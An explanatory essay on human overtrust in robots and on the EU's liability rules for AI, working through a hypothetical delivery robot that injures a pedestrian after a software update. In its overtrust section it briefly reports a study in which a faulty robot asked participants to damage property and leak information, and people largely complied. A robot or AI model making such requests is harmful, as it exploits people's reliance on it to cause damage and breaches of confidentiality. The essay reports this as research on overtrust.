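*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) examines overreliance on robots and automated systems in general, not only among pilots. Dheu was one of its eleven authors. The paper reviews existing research and sets an agenda for more, but reports no experiment of its own. It came out of a half-day online workshop at a conference on human-robot interaction in September 2020, where 25 participants from fields including law, philosophy, communication and robotics discussed the subject.

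The participants agreed that overtrust occurs when people expect more of a robot or automated system than it can do. They considered reliance essential to the idea. A mistaken belief that a car's sensors work in fog does no harm until someone relies on the car to drive in fog. The authors distinguish overtrust from complacency, which means failing to monitor a system, as when a pilot stops checking the instruments.

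They review an experiment in which Robinette and colleagues found that people in a simulated emergency tended to follow a robot instead of the emergency signs, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. In another study, by Salem and colleagues, participants considered a faulty robot less reliable but still carried out most of its odd requests, including some that damaged property or leaked information. So seeing a machine make mistakes may not be enough to stop people relying on it. But people in a study may assume that the researchers will not let anything terrible happen, and they might be more careful elsewhere.

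Much of the research agenda concerns why people misjudge robots. Aroyo and colleagues want a definition of overtrust that different disciplines can share, and more work on robots that mislead people, for example by appearing to feel empathy. They doubt the common advice to avoid making robots seem human. A human-like robot may seem kinder than it is, but it may also seem more likely to make mistakes, which could weaken people's belief that machines are infallible. They also call for research on the companies and institutions around a robot, on liability, and on education. For example, they ask whether passengers in autonomous vehicles should need safety training and a licence.

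The authors' discussion of liability is mostly about cars. They imagine a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving well, and compare this with the crash of Joshua Brown's Tesla. The driver may well be at fault. Belgium's Highway Code requires drivers to be able to carry out the necessary manoeuvres at all times and to keep the vehicle under control, which cancels much of the benefit of automation. This requirement may also be unrealistic. The authors cite research suggesting that drivers cannot realistically be expected to take over properly within seconds.

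They argue that users should be able to trust an autonomous vehicle without risking liability, and that an insurer, operator or producer should pay instead. Product liability already shifts some of the cost to producers. If a carmaker advertises how safe its automated system is, the public is entitled to expect more of the system, so a court may more readily find it defective. This is sensible when the advertising caused the overtrust.

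The argument for freeing the user from liability assumes that the car no longer needs supervision. If the car still needs supervision, freeing the user from liability removes one reason to pay attention, while holding the user liable means blaming someone for a lapse that the design made likely. The choice depends partly on whether the threat of liability makes people more careful, which Aroyo and colleagues say needs more research.

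## The European Union's liability rules for AI

The overtrust paper proposed that an insurer, an operator or a producer should pay when someone relies on an autonomous vehicle and it causes harm. EU legislators have disagreed about whether to focus on operators or producers. In 2020 the European Parliament wanted to make operators of AI systems liable. In 2022 the European Commission, which normally has the sole right to propose EU legislation, chose to concentrate on producers. Dheu and De Bruyne found problems in both approaches.

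For example, suppose a logistics company uses robots to deliver groceries along the pavement. The manufacturer updates the robots' software, and a week later one swerves into a pedestrian, who falls and breaks an ankle.

### Parliament's 2020 draft

*Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020) set out Parliament's approach and included recommendations for a new EU regulation. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP group, wrote the draft report for the Legal Affairs Committee. It made the "deployer" liable, meaning the person who decides on the use of the AI system, controls the risk and benefits from its operation. In the example, that is most obviously the logistics company.

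An annex listed high-risk systems and the critical sectors that use them, such as transport. If the annex covered the robot, the company would be strictly liable, with force majeure as its only defence, and would have to carry liability insurance. The draft capped compensation at €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property damage.

For all other systems the deployer was liable only for fault, but it had to prove that it was not at fault. The company could do this by showing that it had chosen a suitable robot, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. Oddly, installing last week's update would help the company prove that it had been careful, even if the update made the robot swerve. The pedestrian might then get nothing from the company and have to sue the manufacturer under the 1985 PLD. But if an untraceable hacker had caused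 the swerve, the company would have to pay.

In *An EU Perspective on Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on the draft, De Bruyne and Dheu welcomed the initiative but criticised it on four grounds. One was that it treated the PLD as more or less adequate for AI, when the directive needed several amendments before claims could be effective. At the time, it was still unclear whether software was a "product". This is a serious gap for the pedestrian, because once the company has proved that it took care, a claim under the PLD is the only one left.

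They also objected that the draft applied one framework to every sector and did not seem to consider existing liability regimes. Cars have compulsory insurance and airlines have the Montreal Convention, so a strict new rule for deployers would have overlapped with both. This objection is weaker for pavement robots, which in many places have no regime of their own.

Another criticism was that the draft left terms such as "force majeure" and "due diligence" to national law, which undermined the aim of harmonising the rules. Force majeure was the only defence in high-risk cases. If one country's courts accepted an unpredictable software error as force majeure and another's did not, the outcome of an injured pedestrian's claim would depend on which country heard it.

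De Bruyne and Dheu also thought the caps might be too low for some accidents. If thirty people injured in one bus crash had to share €10 million, they would receive an average of about €333,000, which may not pay for lifelong care. De Bruyne and Dheu criticised the annex for leaving out healthcare, which the Commission had named as a sector with significant risks, and the definition of a deployer for being broad and unclear. A supermarket that offers robot deliveries might have been liable along with the logistics company, because it also decides to use the robots and benefits from them.

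Parliament adopted a resolution based on the draft in October 2020, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The resolution at least partly addressed two of these points by calling for a revision of the PLD and replacing the deployer with two kinds of operator. The "frontend" operator controls the system's use and benefits from it, like the logistics company. The "backend" operator keeps supplying data and services after the sale, as a manufacturer does when it sends out updates. Lawyers still disagreed about whether a victim could sue such a manufacturer under the new rules or had to use the PLD.

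The resolution was only a request to the Commission, which took a different direction.

### The Commission turns to producers

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive together. It dropped the idea of strict liability for operators and aimed both proposals mainly at the companies that develop AI.

There is a good argument for this. As with a self-driving car, the manufacturer has far more control over the system's behaviour than the user does. Making the user strictly liable would mostly encourage people to use the system less, without making it any safer.

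The argument is weaker for the logistics company. The company, not the manufacturer, decides how many robots to run and whether to send them past a school at the end of the day, and those decisions affect how many people get hurt.

The pedestrian's claim would still have been for fault under national law, but the AILD would have made it easier to prove. The pedestrian could have asked a court to order the manufacturer or the logistics company to disclose evidence about the robot, such as the test results for the update. The court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and to take account of confidential information. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Such orders would have been available only for high-risk AI as defined in the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, so the parties might first have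 had to argue whether a grocery robot qualified.

Suppose the test results showed that the manufacturer had skipped a safety test required by the AI Act. The manufacturer could still say that the robot would have swerved anyway. The AILD's "presumption of causality" was meant for this situation. A court would have presumed that the fault led to the robot's behaviour on three conditions:

- the pedestrian had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it;
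- the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced what the robot did;
- the pedestrian had shown that the robot's behaviour caused the injury.

The manufacturer could then try to disprove the link. In a high-risk case, it could also avoid the presumption by showing that the pedestrian had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link directly. The presumption covered only the link between the skipped test and the swerve, so it would not help a pedestrian who could not find a fault.

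Under the revised PLD, the pedestrian needs to prove a defect but not fault. The directive now expressly lists software as a product, which includes any AI, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*. The pedestrian can therefore sue the company that wrote the navigation software as well as the company that built the robot. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

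The robot's recent update also affects the manufacturer's liability. Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when it went on the market and that the defect appeared later. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, explains that the new directive relaxes this focus on the moment of sale because the manufacturer may keep control of the product afterwards. A manufacturer that can still update the robot stays responsible for defects that its updates introduce. A court can also consider how the robot's ability to keep learning affects its safety. But the robot is not defective merely because the manufacturer later releases a better version.

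The pedestrian still has to prove the defect, but the revised PLD offers several ways to do it. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer of any product, not just high-risk AI, to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Driving into someone standing still on a wide, empty pavement looks like an obvious malfunction, but hitting the pedestrian while swerving to avoid a dog probably does not.

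In the dog case, the pedestrian could fall back on a more general presumption. Under the Commission's draft, a court could presume that the robot was defective if the technology's complexity made the defect excessively difficult to prove and the pedestrian showed that the robot contributed to the injury and was likely to have been defective. A court could apply a similar presumption to the causal link. The manufacturer could dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or disprove the defect.

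The pedestrian can claim for the ankle injury, any medically recognised psychological harm and a broken phone, but not for a laptop used only for work.

### When the "product" keeps changing

In *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (2023), De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing evaluated the two proposals against the problems legal scholars had already identified. They welcomed both, but found inconsistencies and unclear terms. They were also concerned about the position of claimants, how the proposals would interact with other EU initiatives, and how courts would interpret the rules on fault.

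The revised PLD relied on words such as "relevant", "substantial" and "proportionate", which national judges would have to interpret. The AILD left the meaning of "fault" to national law. Belgian law at the time also required the person to have acted freely and been able to judge the consequences, and it was unclear whether the AILD allowed a country to keep such a condition. Dheu and De Bruyne had found the same weakness in Parliament's draft, and it is hard to avoid in any directive that builds on national liability law.

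Their more fundamental objection was to using the revised PLD to cover all liability issues with AI. In their view, this loses the connection to the "product", the concept on which the regime rests. Product liability developed for things that leave a factory finished. The maker decides the design, the buyer takes the product away, and a court can later ask whether it was safe enough. The robot changes with each update and may depend on a map service and a remote server, so it is harder to say where the product ends or which version the court should judge.

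The objection is stronger for some kinds of AI than for others. The revised PLD addresses it reasonably well for the robot, because it replaces the moment of sale with the period in which the manufacturer keeps control. The robot is still a physical machine that hit someone, and people can form expectations about how safe it should be.

The rules are harder to apply to chatbots. The European Law Institute expects European courts to see cases like those in the United States, where people are suing chatbot providers over designs that allegedly contributed to addiction, depression or suicide. Software is a product under the new directive, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that the information in a newspaper article is not. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, a court will have to decide whether the harm came from the software or from the information, and the word "product"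 does not help much with that.

### How strict, and for whom?

Dheu and De Bruyne published two more works on the subject in 2023, both listed by researchportal.be. In one, *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law*, they argue that any policy decision about liability for AI involves several further decisions, and that recommendations that ignore these may be too simple to implement. Their examples are the burden of proof and strict liability.

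After choosing strict liability, Parliament's drafters still had to decide which systems to cover, who would pay and how much, what insurance to require and what defences to allow. Most of the blog post's criticisms concern those decisions rather than strict liability itself. Two other proposals for stricter rules also differ mainly on such details.

Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, calls the Commission's two proposals "half-hearted" and wants to replace them with a single, fully harmonising regulation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would leave less room for national variation than a directive. Hacker also considers the contrast between a fault-based AILD and a strict PLD fictional. This view has some merit, because proving that software is defective can come close to proving that a more careful developer would have written it differently.

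Hacker would reserve "truly strict" liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Credit scoring is different because it is supposed to harm some people by turning down applicants who are unlikely to repay. If a lender were strictly liable for every refusal, it could hardly use the system. Hacker therefore suggests that such systems may face only rebuttable presumptions of defectiveness and causality. Consumers who use AI would generally be liable only for fault.

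The 2025 study for Parliament also favours strict liability, but with a different scope. Bertolini criticises the AILD as complex to apply and useful in only a few concrete cases, and proposes a special strict liability rule instead. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the rule would apply to high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them. Providers, deployers or both would be liable, depending on how involved they were. They would be liable even if they had been careful, and their only defences would be force majeure and possibly the victim's own reckless behaviour. Compensation would not be capped, which would address De Bruyne and Dheu's concern about the 2020 draft.

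If the robot counted as high-risk, this would be the simplest regime for the pedestrian, who would only have to show that the robot caused the injury. The logistics company could compensate the pedestrian and then sue the manufacturer under the PLD. The company is a professional user with many robots, so it is better placed than the pedestrian to investigate the update and combine similar claims.

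The difficulty is the link to the AI Act, whose high-risk category includes systems such as credit scoring and recruitment tools. The study's rule would cover "physical or virtual harm". Hacker had already objected to using the AI Act's category for liability, arguing that a system can pose a risk to society without the kind of individual risk that justifies strict liability. That objection seems right for a recruitment tool that correctly rejects an unqualified applicant. It is weak for a robot that knocks people over, so a rule limited to physical harm would avoid most of the disagreement.

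### The law that remains

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AILD because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to make another proposal, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability*. The announcement came just after US vice president JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

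The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the official record of the AILD proposal, mentions a 2024 study in which Parliament's research service proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI and eventually turning it into a regulation on software liability. Parliament's Internal Market Committee, however, called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. Voss, who was now responsible for the AILD in Parliament, had planned to publish a draft report in June. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

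Civil society groups had asked the Commission to start work on a replacement at once. In CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), they conceded that the AILD could be improved but said the EU needed rules to fill the gap. Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the withdrawal complicates the law by leaving companies with 27 different national regimes. The complaint is fair, though the AILD would have solved only part of the problem, because it would have set minimum standards of proof but left each country's definition of fault in place.

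The pedestrian loses little from the withdrawal when suing the manufacturer, because the revised PLD offers similar help and does not require fault. But a claim against the logistics company for sending the robot into a crowd now depends entirely on national law, as does a claim by a job applicant whom recruitment software rejected because of her ethnicity. The revised PLD does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, and the AILD could have helped with both.

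Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised PLD into national law, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). In Belgium this means amending Articles 6.41 to 6.55 of the Civil Code, which did not yet reflect the directive when ALTIUS published *The new Product Liability Directive*. The new rules apply only to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. If the logistics company was already using its robot before then, the pedestrian's claim would normally fall under the 1985 rules, even if the faulty update arrived in 2027. The pedestrian's lawyer might argue that a large enough update had turned the robot into a new product.
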